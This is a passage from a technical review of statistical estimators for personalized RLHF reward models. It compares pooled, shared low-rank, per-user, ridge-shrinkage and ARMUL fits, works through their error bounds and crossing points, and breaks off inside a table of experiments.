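The discarded part also affects the policy. In the proof by Lee and colleagues, the bound on lost reward contains S⊥ both directly and through the radius, so their published rate of 1/√n relies on exact low rank. With a tail, the bound would level off at a multiple of √E, where E is the tail energy. The sharper version of the bound by Liu, Wang and colleagues also depends on the square root of the tail energy.

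Liu, Wang and colleagues include misfit in their confidence radius, but they use the smallest bi of any user. The true parameters of a user with a larger misfit can then lie outside the confidence set, in which case the argument for that user's policy fails. A radius based on each user's own bi would fix this in theory, but nobody knows bi.

Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, construct intervals for reward differences and rankings without requiring exact low rank. They assume that each item has a few hidden features and that each user's reward is a smooth function of them, which a small number q of shared basis functions can approximate. They treat q as known. But the largest approximation error in any reward difference must be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of users or the number of item pairs, whichever is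 larger. For 780 users and 40 items, which form 780 pairs, the error must be much smaller than 0.036.

Fan and colleagues' intervals for the average user depend less on low rank than their intervals for individuals. After a first fit, they correct each predicted reward difference using the user's actual choice. The correction removes most of the approximation error on average, but it is very noisy for a single user, who makes at most one choice per pair. Averaging over many users removes the noise. For an individual, they project the corrected matrix back to rank q, which brings back the approximation error that any rank-q matrix must have. Averaging is less useful in RLHF because annotators seldom judge exactly the same pairs.

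In Fan and colleagues' simulations on synthetic data, where the components of the reward functions decay like 1/j², the 95% intervals for how one user ranks an item contained the true rank at least 99.4% of the time. The intervals were wide, with average widths between 54% and 82% of all possible ranks. In another test, they built a reward matrix from how long 780 users watched 40 videos and simulated comparisons from it. For the one user they report, they list ten of the videos and describe the intervals as covering the true ranks, but one interval ran from 34 to 38 for a video with a true rank of 33. A single miss could be due to chance, so it doesn't show whether the tail was responsible.

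### New users

The theorem of Liu, Wang and colleagues covers only the N users in the training data. If a system freezes the learned subspace, every reward vector it can produce for a new user lies in that subspace. If the user's true vector is θ, the squared error is at least the squared length of the component of θ orthogonal to the subspace. Comparisons from the user reduce only the error within the subspace.

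Suppose the frozen subspace covers accuracy and length, and a new user who cares about accuracy and humour has the vector (3, 0, 0, 2). The error floor is 2² = 4. Shrinkage also makes the fitted weight on accuracy tend to 1.9 instead of 3, which raises the limiting error to 5.1. When choosing between two random responses, the user loses 17% of the improvement that a perfect model would bring.

The error floor can be even higher for *LoRe*, which constrains its weights so that a new user's reward function must be an average of the shared ones. It therefore can't represent someone whose preferences agree with the shared functions but are much stronger.

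The training users' misfit usually underestimates this floor, because the subspace was chosen to fit them. Suppose people disagree in 50 equally strong directions, with normally distributed weights, and a developer knows the exact reward vectors of 50 users. The best 10-dimensional subspace for those users keeps about 53% of their energy, but it keeps only 20% on average for new users from the same population. With thousands of training users the difference would be small, but many preference datasets have only a few hundred annotators. A developer can get a better estimate by learning the subspace without some of the annotators and then fitting only their weights, as the system would for a new user. Removing the floor requires an estimator that lets a user's vector leave the subspace.

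## When an imperfect shared subspace beats pooled or per-user fitting

A shared subspace that misses some of what users care about can still be the best choice, because pooled and per-user fits have large errors of their own.

Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, write the pooled, shared-subspace and per-user estimators as one minimisation under progressively looser constraints. A pooled fit is a matrix with identical rows, which has rank 1, so each model class contains the one before it. A larger class can always fit the truth at least as well, so the only reason to choose a smaller one is to reduce estimation error.

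### The three errors

Let B be the between-user variation, the average squared distance between a user's reward vector and the average vector. Let A be the tail energy per user, which a rank-r model leaves out. As before, N users make n comparisons each, τ is the noise per comparison, and the features are uncorrelated with unit variance.

| Estimator | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
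| Pooled | B | τd/(Nn) |
| Rank r | A | τr(N + d − r)/(Nn) |
| Per-user | 0 | τd/n |

Take the earlier example of 200 users and 50 features, with τ = 4 and energies per user of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Suppose also that the users share the first direction, each with a weight of 1 on it, and that their weights on each other direction average to zero. B is then the sum of the other 49 energies, 0.625. With 100 comparisons per user, the total errors are about 0.635 for pooling, 0.40 for rank 4 and 2.0 for separate fits.

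The singular values don't determine the pooled error. If half the users had a weight of +1 on the first direction and half had −1, the singular values would be the same, but the pooled vector would be close to zero and its error would be about 1.6.

### Crossing points

Setting the per-user error equal to the rank-r error shows that separate fits win once

n > τ·[ d − r(N + d − r)/N ] / A.

The bracket equals (N − r)(d − r)/N, which is the number of parameters per user that the rank-r model saves. Separate fits therefore do better when the tail energy exceeds the noise from estimating those extra parameters. For rank 4, the bracket is 45.1 and A is 0.20, so the crossing point is about 895 comparisons per user.

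The same calculation for pooling shows that rank r wins once

n > τ·[ r(N + d − r) − d ] / ( N·(B − A) ).

Among the three estimators, pooling is best below about 44 comparisons per user, the rank-4 fit is best from 44 to 895, and separate fits are best above that. Recruiting more users from the same population barely changes these limits, which would be 38 and 913 with unlimited users.

Adjusting the rank to the amount of data widens the range over which a low-rank fit beats both pooled and separate fits. Rank 2 overtakes pooling at about 36 comparisons per user, and some low-rank fit beats separate fits until about 7,550 comparisons per user, when the weakest of the 50 directions becomes worth keeping.

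A given rank may also never be the best choice. Its best chance is where the two alternatives tie, at n of about τd/B, or 318 here. Comparing errors at that point gives a simple condition, up to a correction of order 1/N:

A/B + r(N + d − r)/(Nd) < 1.

The first term is the tail energy as a share of the between-user variation, and the second is the share of the Nd parameters that the model uses. For rank 4 these are 32% and 10%, so the condition holds easily.

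These error figures are first-order estimates, and some are more reliable than others. The figure for separate fits is much too low when n is close to d. In linear regression with normally distributed features, the factor d/n becomes d/(n − d − 1), which raises the error at 100 comparisons from 2.0 to about 4.1. With binary choices, the unpenalised fit may have no finite solution. The tilting of weak directions raises the rank-4 error from 0.40 to about 0.44. The pooled figure is nearly right, because the shrinkage caused by leaving out differences between users adds less than 0.01.

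The comparison changes with real embeddings. In the Community Alignment experiment of Eldagla and colleagues, which had 4,096 features, the estimation errors at τ = 4 and rank 8 would be about 0.36 for pooling, 3.0 for the shared subspace and 73 for separate fits. Separate unpenalised fits would be far too inaccurate to be useful, which leaves pooling and the shared subspace. To beat pooling, the shared subspace would have to capture about 2.7 units of between-user variation, which requires strong disagreements. With 5,000 users instead of 200, it would have to capture only 0.24 units. Correlated features would lower all of these figures.

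This may help explain why the evidence for personalization is mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) notes that some studies report gains from personalized reward models, while others find that non-personalized baselines often match or beat them. A dataset with a few hundred annotators and a few hundred comparisons from each could plausibly fall on either side of the crossing point.

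### Whether another method could avoid the trade-off

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, compare pooling with separate fits in federated learning, where many devices train models together while keeping their data to themselves. They prove that, up to constants, one of the two always has the best possible worst-case error. For logistic regression, their lower bound on the average squared error in the reward vectors is of order

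min( d/n, B ) + d/(Nn).

Pooling matches this when B is small, and separate fits match it when B is large.

A shared subspace may still beat pooled and per-user fitting, even though the theorem seems to rule this out. The theorem's worst case covers every population with a given B, including those whose members differ equally in all directions. The problem is easier when users differ mainly in a few directions, but neither pooling nor separate fits exploit this. The theorem also requires users to have similar amounts of data and treats the curvature of the loss as a constant. Chen and colleagues warn that the omitted constants matter in practice and that neither baseline is necessarily good enough.

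Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound for their setting of similar subspaces, where h is the largest distance between any user's subspace and a central one. For linear regression with reward vectors of roughly unit length, the error of the worst-served user is at least of order

min( √(dr/(Nn)) + √(r/n) + h, √(d/n) ),

up to logarithms. After squaring, the comparison is again between misfit and the cost of a separate fit. Sharing helps while h² is well below d/n. Beyond that point, no method can guarantee everyone a better rate than separate fits already give. (Some estimators achieve the smaller of the two without knowing h.)

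### A flat spectrum and ridge shrinkage

If the same total energy is instead spread evenly over all 50 directions, one of which is again common to everyone, each direction has an energy of 0.0325 per user. The pooled error at 100 comparisons rises to about 1.60, while the error of separate fits stays at 2.0. Rank 4 has an error of 1.69, and higher ranks do no better, because each of the first directions adds nearly 0.05 in estimation error and removes only 0.0325. In this population the condition above fails at every rank, so no amount of data makes truncation better than both alternatives.

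The users still differ, and there is still a way to use their data jointly. Ridge shrinkage fits each user separately but adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the pooled vector. To first order, this moves a user's own estimate part of the way towards the pooled one:

estimate = pooled + w·(own − pooled).

If V = τd/n is the error of a separate fit, the average error is (1 − w)²B + w²V, plus the small error in the pooled vector itself. The best weight is w = B/(B + V), which gives

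BV/(B + V).

This is always below both B and V. For the flat spectrum, w is 0.44 and the error is about 0.9.

| Error at 100 comparisons per user | Energies of 1/j² | Flat spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.635 | 1.60 |
| Rank 4 | 0.40 | 1.69 |
| Per-user | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ridge towards the pooled vector | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Ridge doesn't contradict the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which ignores factors of two. BV/(B + V) is at least half the smaller of B and V, so shrinkage can at best halve the error of the better baseline. A good subspace can reduce the error far more. If there are many users and they differ in only r directions, the error is about r/d times that of a separate fit for each user.

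Cheng, Chadha and Duchi (2021), in *Federated Asymptotics*, calculate the exact limiting error of ridge shrinkage for linear regression when there are many users and each has fewer observations than features. The best penalty weight is the noise variance times d/n, divided by the squared distance between the user's vector and the average. They prove that ridge with this weight has a lower error than pooling or separate fits, even separate fits with their own ridge penalty. The same formula works with more observations than features. At d/n = ½ it gives 0.97 for the flat spectrum, so the first-order figure of 0.89 is only slightly optimistic.

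Cheng and colleagues also tested this on four image and text datasets, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network. Tuning the pooled model on each user's data gave higher accuracy than either baseline in every case, with or without the ridge penalty. These were ordinary prediction tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters, with no preference comparisons.

The best penalty depends on B, which a developer can estimate from the data. The separate fits scatter around their average by about B + V, so subtracting the noise V leaves about B. The classical James–Stein estimator does essentially this, and Duan and Wang show that it is ridge shrinkage with the penalty set from the observed scatter. When four or more quantities are measured with equal normal noise, shrinking the measurements towards their average this way gives a lower expected total squared error than using them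 separately, whatever the true values are.

Ridge can outperform a fixed-rank model even when the spectrum decays. In the 1/j² example, rank 4 beats ridge only between about 57 and 520 comparisons per user. A rank that grows with the data does better, with an error of 0.19 against 0.28 at 400 comparisons. Pooling and unpenalised separate fits are easy to beat, so a low-rank model that beats them but not ridge gives little evidence that the subspace itself is useful.

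### Users who lose from sharing

Under the rank-r model, a user with squared misfit b has an error of about b plus the estimation error. With a separate fit, the same user has an error of τd/n. In the 1/j² example with 100 comparisons, rank 4 is worse than a separate fit for this user if b is above 1.8, which is nine times the average squared misfit. If the weights on each direction are normally distributed, almost no users have a misfit that large.

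With more data, the average error becomes a less reliable guide to which fit is better for an individual user. At 800 comparisons per user, rank 4 still has a lower average error than separate fits, 0.226 against 0.25. But about 30% of users would now do better with a separate fit, because their misfit is above 0.225. The average is still lower with sharing because the other 70% gain more in total than these users lose.

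Users whose tastes are very close to average can lose too. At 100 comparisons, the pooled vector would serve about 30% of users better than rank 4, which adds noise by estimating weights they hardly need. Each of these users loses at most about 0.19. There is no such limit on the loss of a user whose preferences lie mostly in the tail, though pooling serves that user no better.

Ridge has the same problem in a milder form. It does worse than a separate fit for any user whose squared distance from the average is above V + 2B, or about 5.2 in the flat example. Duan and Wang stress that James–Stein shrinkage improves average accuracy without guaranteeing an improvement for each individual, and that it can do much worse than separate estimates for users far from most others. More data eventually helps these users, though, because w approaches 1.

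Choosing the right rank doesn't necessarily rescue a lone dissenter. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, study how accurately data from many tasks can identify a shared subspace. If λ = σr²/N is the strength of the weakest shared direction per user, the squared error in the subspace is of order

d/(λnN) + d/(λ²n²N),

when r is treated as a constant. No estimator has a better worst-case rate over populations with the same λ. The result holds for linear regression with well-behaved features, and for binary outcomes such as choices if the features are normally distributed.

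One of their examples resembles the earlier 99-to-1 population, with N − 1 like-minded users, one dissenter and reward vectors of length 1. Then λ is 1/N, and the formula gives d/n + dN/n². The first term is the error of a separate fit to the dissenter's data, so the bound shows no benefit to this user from sharing. Once N exceeds n, the second term dominates, and each extra member of the majority loosens the bound.

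A direction that few users care about matters less if it never changes which response is best. Kang studies systems that learn while they serve users and assumes that the shared reward functions fit everyone exactly. If the users' weights on these functions span every direction that can change the best response, a greedy learner's total loss of reward stays bounded however long it runs. Otherwise, the total loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

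Differences between groups also appear in trained reward models. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared several personalized methods on Personal-LLM, a benchmark in which some preferences are much more common than others. A model trained with the standard pooled loss predicted 87.9% of the majority's choices and 56.7% of the minority's. The personalized method GPO raised the majority's figure to 88.8% but lowered the minority's to 34.0%, which is worse than guessing. Another, P-RLHF, improved both, to 89.3% and 70.3%. These models are neural networks, not linear subspaces, so they don't test the formulas above, but they do show that a personalized model can serve unusual users worse than a pooled one.

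### When a common subspace is no help to a new user

*How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) constructs a population in which a subspace learned from earlier users is useless to a new user, even with unlimited earlier users and unlimited data from each. The setting is linear regression, so users give numerical ratings instead of choices.

In their construction, k of the d features vary a lot, with variance 1, and the other d − k vary little, with variance ε. Each user's vector is the sum of two parts:

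- a part of length 1 in a random direction among the k high-variance features
- a part of length 1/√(2ε) in a random direction within a fixed k-dimensional subspace of the low-variance features.

The learner fits a k-dimensional subspace, which can contain only one of these parts. The high-variance part contributes 1 to the variance of a user's ratings. The low-variance part is a longer vector when ε is below ½, but contributes only ε × 1/(2ε) = ½. A fit that minimises prediction error therefore keeps the k high-variance features.

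This is the wrong part to keep for a new user, because weights on k known features are easy to learn from a few ratings. Finding the right k-dimensional subspace among the other d − k features is harder, and the earlier users' data could have revealed that subspace. Chua and colleagues prove that any method that starts from the learned subspace has a worst-case error of at least order σ²d/n on the new user, even if it can then adjust the fit in any direction. Here σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of ratings. Ordinary regression on the new user's own ratings achieves the same rate.

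The theorem shows that the common subspace is no better than learning from the new user alone. If the system also freezes the subspace, as *LoRe* does, it eventually does worse than a separate fit. A typical new user's error never falls below ½, because the frozen subspace misses the low-variance part, while the error of a separate fit is about σ²d/n, which falls below ½ once n exceeds 2σ²d.

In this construction the matrix of all users' vectors has rank 2k, so a 2k-dimensional subspace would contain both parts and avoid the failure. The failure occurs because the chosen rank is too low and the loss prioritises directions by how much they affect predictions, not by how hard they are to learn. Validation on the earlier users could still favour a larger rank, since the missing directions would explain a third of the variance in their noise-free ratings.

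Chua and colleagues get a better result at the original rank by letting each earlier user's subspace differ slightly from the common one during training. These small adjustments can absorb the high-variance part, so the common subspace can capture the other part. In simulations with k = 2 and 1,000 earlier tasks, this method found the useful subspace, while the method that keeps the subspace frozen did not. The gap between the two methods' worst-case errors widened as the number of features and the amount of data from the new user grew together.

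## Estimators that let each user depart from the shared subspace

A fixed-rank model puts every user's reward vector inside the shared subspace. A looser model gives each user an extra term:

θi = B·zi + δi.

The r columns of B are the shared directions, zi holds user i's weights on them, and δi is an individual deviation that can point anywhere in feature space. Any set of reward vectors can be written as Bzi + δi, whatever its spectrum. But the deviations alone have Nd parameters, as many as fitting each user separately, so the estimator needs a penalty that keeps δi small unless user i's comparisons give good evidence for a larger deviation.

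Duan and Wang call their version adaptive and robust multi-task learning (ARMUL). It minimises

Σi [ Li(θi) + λ·‖θi − B·zi‖ ]

over all the θi, B and zi, where Li is the average negative log-likelihood of user i's comparisons. Setting λ to zero gives separate fits, and a very large λ gives the ordinary shared-subspace estimator. The penalty uses the length of the deviation, where ridge shrinkage would use the squared length. The difference is easiest to see when each user has only one unknown number.

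### One number per user

Suppose the unknown number is a user's weight on response length, and each user's own ratings give an estimate xi with a standard error of 1. In 1961 James and Stein proposed moving each estimate towards the overall average x̄:

x̄ + (1 − (N − 3)/S)·(xi − x̄),

where S is the sum of the squared distances from x̄. If all N true values are equal, the expected total squared error is 3, compared with N for the users' own estimates and 1 for the plain average. This is the ridge shrinkage of the previous section, so every distance shrinks by the same fraction and the users furthest from the average move the most.

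ARMUL moves each estimate towards a common centre by a fixed amount λ, or all the way if the estimate starts within λ of the centre. A squared penalty has zero slope at the centre, so even weak evidence moves the estimate slightly away from it. ARMUL's penalty is unsquared and has a slope of λ right up to the centre, so the estimate stays exactly there unless the user's own loss is steeper than λ at that point. The centre is a Huber estimate, a kind of average in which a user further than λ away has no more influence than one at distance λ.

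The next table gives expected squared errors when 99 users have a true value of 0 and one dissenter has a true value of 10.

| Method | 99 similar users, total | Dissenter | All 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimates | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Plain average for everyone | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| James–Stein | 27 | 25 | 52 |
| ARMUL with λ = 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Without the dissenter, the James–Stein total would be 3. One unusual user inflates the observed scatter so much that the other 99 lose much of the benefit of shrinkage. ARMUL protects them and also limits the dissenter's loss, although the dissenter would still do better alone. Earlier "limited translation" estimators cap shrinkage for the same reason.

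Duan and Wang prove a general version. Suppose all but a fraction ε of the users have true values within δ of a common value, the rest can have any value, and each user supplies n ratings with a noise variance of 1. With high probability, the average squared error is then at most of order

1/(Nn) + min(δ², 1/n) + ε/n,

up to a factor of log N. The three terms come from estimating the centre, from the users' departures from it, and from not knowing which users are the outliers. Duan and Wang also prove a minimax lower bound of the same form, which holds even for an estimator that knows ε and δ. ARMUL uses neither.

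The theorem's constants are much less impressive than its rate. It requires λ to be at least 6√2·√(log N + 2) standard errors, or about 22 standard errors for 100 users. With that λ, ARMUL would pool the dissenter in the table with everyone else. In their experiments, Duan and Wang choose the constant by cross-validation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### ARMUL with a shared subspace

With many features, the same reasoning applies to the whole vector. For a given B·zi, the fitted deviation is zero if the gradient of Li at B·zi has length at most λ. Otherwise, the gradient at the fitted vector has length λ. If the loss has curvature of at least κ around the user's own best fit, the ARMUL estimate therefore lies within λ/κ of that fit, however poorly the subspace suits the user. A separate fit has an error of order √(d/n), so choosing λ of that order keeps ARMUL's error within a constant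 factor of the separate fit's error. A squared penalty doesn't give this bound, because its gradient grows with the size of the deviation.

The algorithm alternates between two updates. With B and the weights fixed, it takes a gradient step on each user's deviation, then shortens the deviation by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. With the deviations fixed, it takes gradient steps on B and the weights. The theorem for the low-rank version applies to the global minimum, which the algorithm may not reach because the joint problem is not convex. According to *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026), it is largely open whether even the simpler problem, with one exactly shared subspace, can be solved. For linear regression without outliers, Tian and colleagues show that any local minimum of the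 ordinary shared-subspace fit, followed by a correction on each user's own data, has the same error bound as the global minimum.

For a fixed rank, Duan and Wang bound every user's error, up to logarithms, by a multiple of

min( √(d/(Nn)) + √(1/n) + δ, √(d/n) ),

where δ is now the length of the largest deviation of any user. They prove a matching lower bound for rank 1 and normally distributed measurements. If δ is below a small multiple of √(d/n), all the fitted deviations are zero with high probability, and ARMUL coincides with the ordinary shared-subspace estimator. The theorem assumes that there are no outliers and that the users' weights spread across the subspace. As Tian and colleagues point out, it also needs n to be of order r²·d.

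A bound of this form guarantees only roughly the smaller of the two existing estimators' errors, but an estimator that lets users deviate can have a lower error than both. In the earlier 1/j² example with 800 comparisons per user, the error is 0.226 for rank 4 and 0.25 for separate fits. Outside the four shared directions, the average squared deviation is 0.20 and the noise in a separate fit is 0.23. To first order, shortening each user's fitted deviation by about 0.35 reduces the total error to 0.13. A user with a very large deviation then has an error of about 0.25 + 0.35² = 0.37, while under the rank-4 model that user's error has no upper limit.

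Duan and Wang also tested how well ARMUL tells sitting from other activities in the smartphone data from 30 volunteers that Tian and colleagues used.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Pooled | 3.48% |
| Separate fits | 1.95% |
| Ordinary shared subspace | 1.30% |
| Deviations from one pooled vector | 1.12% |
| Deviations from a shared subspace | 0.80% |

In this dataset, a pooled vector with individual deviations was more accurate than a strict subspace, and a subspace with individual deviations was the most accurate of the three.

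### Subspaces that differ between users

In the setting of Tian and colleagues, each user has a separate r-dimensional subspace close to a central one. The dissimilarity h is the sine of the largest angle between any user's subspace and the central one, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the notation above, a user's deviation can be up to about √2·h times as long as the user's whole reward vector.

They propose two estimators. The penalised method fits all users jointly, giving each a separate subspace and penalising its unsquared distance from the central subspace. The spectral method avoids this difficult optimisation. It stacks the users' separate fits into a matrix, the same one they use to choose the rank, takes the r strongest directions as the shared subspace, and refits each user's weights within it.

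Both methods finish with a correction step that refits each user's full vector to that user's own data, with an unsquared penalty on the distance from the estimate so far. This keeps the error from rising much above that of fitting each user separately.

The next table compares the bounds for linear regression when reward vectors have length about 1. Each bound limits the largest error among users who are not outliers, and equals the smaller of the last column and the sum of the three middle columns. The table omits constants and logarithms, and ε is the fraction of outliers.

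| Method | Estimation | Dissimilarity | Outliers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact subspace | r√(d/(Nn)) + r/√n | not covered | not covered | none |
| ARMUL | r√(d/(Nn)) + r/√n | r·h | not covered | r√(d/n) |
| Penalised | r√(d/(Nn)) + r/√n | √r·h | ε·r^1.5·√(d/n) | √(d/n) |
| Spectral | √(dr/(Nn)) + √(r/n) | h | √(εr) | √(d/n) |
| Lower bound for any method | √(dr/(Nn)) + √(r/n) | h | εr/√n | √(d/n) |

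Without outliers, the spectral method's bound matches the lower bound, so no method can have a better worst-case rate. The match requires the users' components outside the central subspace to be about equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, the h in the spectral row can grow to √r·h.

With 200 users, 50 features, 100 observations each, rank 4 and no outliers, the error bound is 0.71 for separate fits, 0.3 + h for the spectral method, 0.6 + 2h for the penalised method and 0.6 + 4h for ARMUL. Sharing therefore gives a smaller bound than separate fits if the subspaces differ by less than about 24° for the spectral method, 3° for the penalised method and 1.5° for ARMUL. The differences between the three methods' bounds come more from the proofs than from the methods. In simulations by Tian and colleagues with identical subspaces and no outliers, all three methods had very similar errors.

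The general form of the bounds also depends on the length of the user's reward vector, because the same error in the subspace's angle produces a larger error in the estimate of a longer vector. In a simulation with ten tasks, the correlation between vector length and error was about 0.98 for both methods, while the error of separate regressions did not depend on length. So users with strong preferences gain the least from sharing, at least when the data are numerical ratings.

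Neither method needs to know h, but this adaptation relies on the linear model. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves that for multi-task classification in general, adaptation can be impossible even if the same classifier is best for every task.

### Outlier users

An outlier may be a person with unusual preferences, an annotator who clicks at random or an attacker. Tian and colleagues allow the outliers' data to be arbitrary and bound the error for everyone else. If an outlier's data follow a linear model, the error for that user is of order √(d/n), the same order as from a separate fit. A person with unusual preferences therefore gains nothing from the other users' data but loses little.

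*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) considers datasets where a substantial share of the tasks are outliers, and explicitly does not distinguish between unusual, corrupted and attacked tasks. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the shared subspace. But a reward model developer would want to discard random clicks while serving annotators with dissenting preferences, and needs other information to tell them apart.

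In the example with 100 observations per user, 2% outliers would add 0.11 to the penalised method's bound and 0.28 to the spectral method's, but only 0.008 to the lower bound. The spectral method's outlier term also doesn't shrink with more data, so beyond about 625 observations per user its bound guarantees no improvement over separate fits. Tian and colleagues leave open which algorithm, if any, can reach the lower bound when there are outliers. Their theorems also require the proportion of outliers to be at most a small fraction of 1/r for the spectral method and of 1/r^1.5 for the penalised one.

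Two simulation studies reached different results on how well ARMUL copes with outliers. With 20% outliers, Duan and Wang found that it still worked well for the ordinary users and matched separate fits for the outliers. Tian and colleagues found that 2% outliers were enough to remove its advantage for the ordinary users, and that it did much worse than separate fits for the outliers. The outliers themselves were very different. Duan and Wang's had reward vectors about as long as everyone else's, while Tian and colleagues' had vectors nearly five times as long and features with twice the variance. Real annotators with unusual tastes are probably more like Duan and Wang's outliers, but a few people with extreme preferences could be like Tian and colleagues'.

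### The largest deviation and the average deviation

Both δ in the ARMUL theorem and h in the theorems of Tian and colleagues are set by the user farthest from the shared subspace, or the farthest who is not an outlier. Earlier bounds used the tail energy, which is a sum over users. For the earlier population of 99 like-minded users and one dissenter, a rank-1 model has an average squared deviation of 0.09, but δ is 3, so the ARMUL theorem guarantees no user a better result than a separate fit would give. The difference is moderate in a smoother population. At rank 4 in the 1/j² example, the average squared deviation is 0.20, and the largest among 200 users would typically be about 0.5 if the weights are normally distributed.

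In an appendix, Tian and colleagues prove a more informative bound for the spectral method, using the general model with a shared part and individual deviations. Let D be the matrix whose rows are all the users' deviations. For a user with a reward vector of typical length, and without outliers, the error is at most of order

min( √(dr/(Nn)) + √(r/n) + √(r/N)·‖D‖op + ‖δi‖, √(d/n) ),

up to logarithms. If the shared part is the best rank-r approximation to Θ*, the operator norm ‖D‖op is just σr+1, the first singular value in the tail. The bound thus contains neither the tail sum nor the tail energy. It depends on the strongest dropped direction, which can tilt the learned subspace, and on the user's own deviation. In the population with one dissenter, the misfit terms are 0.3 for each of the 99 similar users instead of 3.

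This bound is also much better when each user deviates from the subspace in their own way. Suppose there are 50 features, and each of 200 users deviates from a four-dimensional subspace by 0.45. If all the deviations lie along one dropped direction, the term with ‖D‖op is 0.9. If each user deviates in an independent random direction, it is about 0.19, because the deviations largely cancel when the method estimates the subspace. Each user still has a misfit of 0.45 from their own deviation. Tian and colleagues note that nobody yet knows the best possible error in this general model.

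All these bounds also rely on the diversity assumption, which says that no shared direction is much weaker than the rest. With energies of 1/j² and r = 4, the fourth direction has an energy of 0.06, while the average over the four is 0.36. The imbalance gets worse as r grows, which also worsens the constants in the bounds.

Most of the theorems also assume that r is known. The thresholding rule described earlier covers subspaces that are either close together or far apart. A smoothly decaying spectrum fits neither case well, because sharing can help even though no rank is correct. Duan and Wang choose r by cross-validation, which at least doesn't depend on a drop in the spectrum.

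### Bradley–Terry rewards and the number of comparisons

The theorems extend to choices between two responses. Duan and Wang's conditions cover logistic regression with reward vectors of bounded length, and Tian and colleagues prove the same rates for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. Tian and colleagues prove their lower bound for linear regression, but a binary choice carries at most a quarter as much information about a reward difference as a rating with noise variance 1, so choices are unlikely to allow a better rate.

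The constants again depend on the curvature of the logistic loss, but less severely than in the matrix-completion bounds, because they depend on the average curvature over a user's comparisons, some of which are close. With normally distributed features, the curvature in the flattest direction falls roughly as the inverse cube of the reward vector's length, rather than exponentially as in the earlier bounds. For a vector of length 3 it is about 0.028, a ninth of the maximum of 0.25. Duan and Wang's detailed low-rank bound multiplies δ by the ratio of largest to smallest curvature, raised to the power 2.5. This factor is about 240 if the population includes both users with vectors of length 3 and users with very weak preferences.

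The number of comparisons needed is a bigger obstacle. Each user's own fit protects against a bad subspace only if it is reasonably accurate. The spectral method needs n to be well above d, and the theorem for the penalised method with binary choices has the r·d requirement mentioned earlier. With 4,096 features and rank 8, the r·d requirement is more than 32,000 comparisons per user, while the median in the Community Alignment sample is 225.

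For linear regression, Tian and colleagues show that the penalised method can work with n only somewhat above r + log N, if one gives up the guarantee of doing no worse than a separate fit. A similar trade-off applies to a new user who joins after training. That user's vector can safely leave the learned subspace if they have made many comparisons, but not if they have made only twenty, and then the dissimilarity between their subspace and the earlier users' remains in the error bound. Users with few comparisons therefore depend most on the shared subspace and have the least protection if it doesn't suit them.

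Tian and colleagues' own test on the smartphone data illustrates what can happen when there are too few observations. They kept all 561 features but trained on only about 140 to 205 samples per volunteer. They also grouped the activities differently from Duan and Wang.

| Method | Rank 5 | Rank 10 | Rank 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 1.66% | 1.66% | 1.66% |
| ARMUL | 2.12% | 1.77% | 1.68% |
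| Spectral | 1.85% | 1.47% | 1.50% |
| Penalised | 1.33% | 1.25% | 1.36% |

At rank 5, both ARMUL and the spectral method did worse than separate fits. The theorems for both methods rule this out, up to constants, when n is large enough. Duan and Wang reduced the data to 101 variables and trained on 225 to 328 samples per volunteer. The shortage of samples may not be the whole explanation, because the classification task and the tuning also differed from what the theorems assume.

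Reducing the features beforehand is an option for reward models too, but then the model can't represent preferences along the discarded features, even as individual deviations. A theoretical alternative is to weaken the proofs' assumption that the features vary by a minimum amount in every direction. Language-model embeddings may be far from satisfying this assumption. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) notes that a separate linear regression can predict well without it, and studies whether multi-task methods can do so while keeping the guarantee of separate fits. The paper covers the case where most users are close to one another and a minority are outliers, but not shared subspaces.

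### Why the data can't certify the gain

ARMUL adapts to δ without knowing it, but without δ, nobody can use the theorem to calculate how accurate the result is. Duan and Wang explain why using the one-number case. The bound contains min(δ², 1/n), and the data determine δ only to within about 1/√n. This makes the bound uncertain by an amount of order 1/n, which is as large as the bound gets, apart from logarithms. The fraction of outliers, ε, adds further ambiguity because many pairs of ε and δ fit the same population. A user with an unusual value can count as an outlier, or δ can be large enough to include them.

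The average gain is fairly easy to check. When users are similar, the average squared deviation from the shared subspace can be estimated from the spread of their separate estimates. The uncertainty is about √(2/N) times the error of a separate estimate, where N is the number of users, so with 200 users it is about a tenth of that error. Held-out comparisons pooled over all users provide a similar check without assuming equal noise.

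A single user rarely provides enough data to show whether sharing helped. In the 1/j² example with 100 comparisons per user, a rank-4 fit should have a log loss roughly 0.2 lower than a separate fit for a typical user. With 20 held-out comparisons from that user, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.16, so the result would often be inconclusive.

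## What experiments with reward models show

If the error bounds describe real behaviour, a fixed-rank model should get worse as the spectral tail grows, and the best rank should rise with the number of comparisons. Most published experiments test whether a new method beats earlier ones and weren't designed to check these predictions. Lee and colleagues tested LoCo-RLHF on simulated users, Bose and colleagues tested *LoRe* on simulated users and real annotators, and Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their shared low-rank adaptation on real annotators. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) compared a shared reward model with separate ones for two simulated groups.

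| Study and data | Training users | Comparisons per user | Rank fitted | Rank of the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, simulation | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 1, 3, 5 | the same as fitted |
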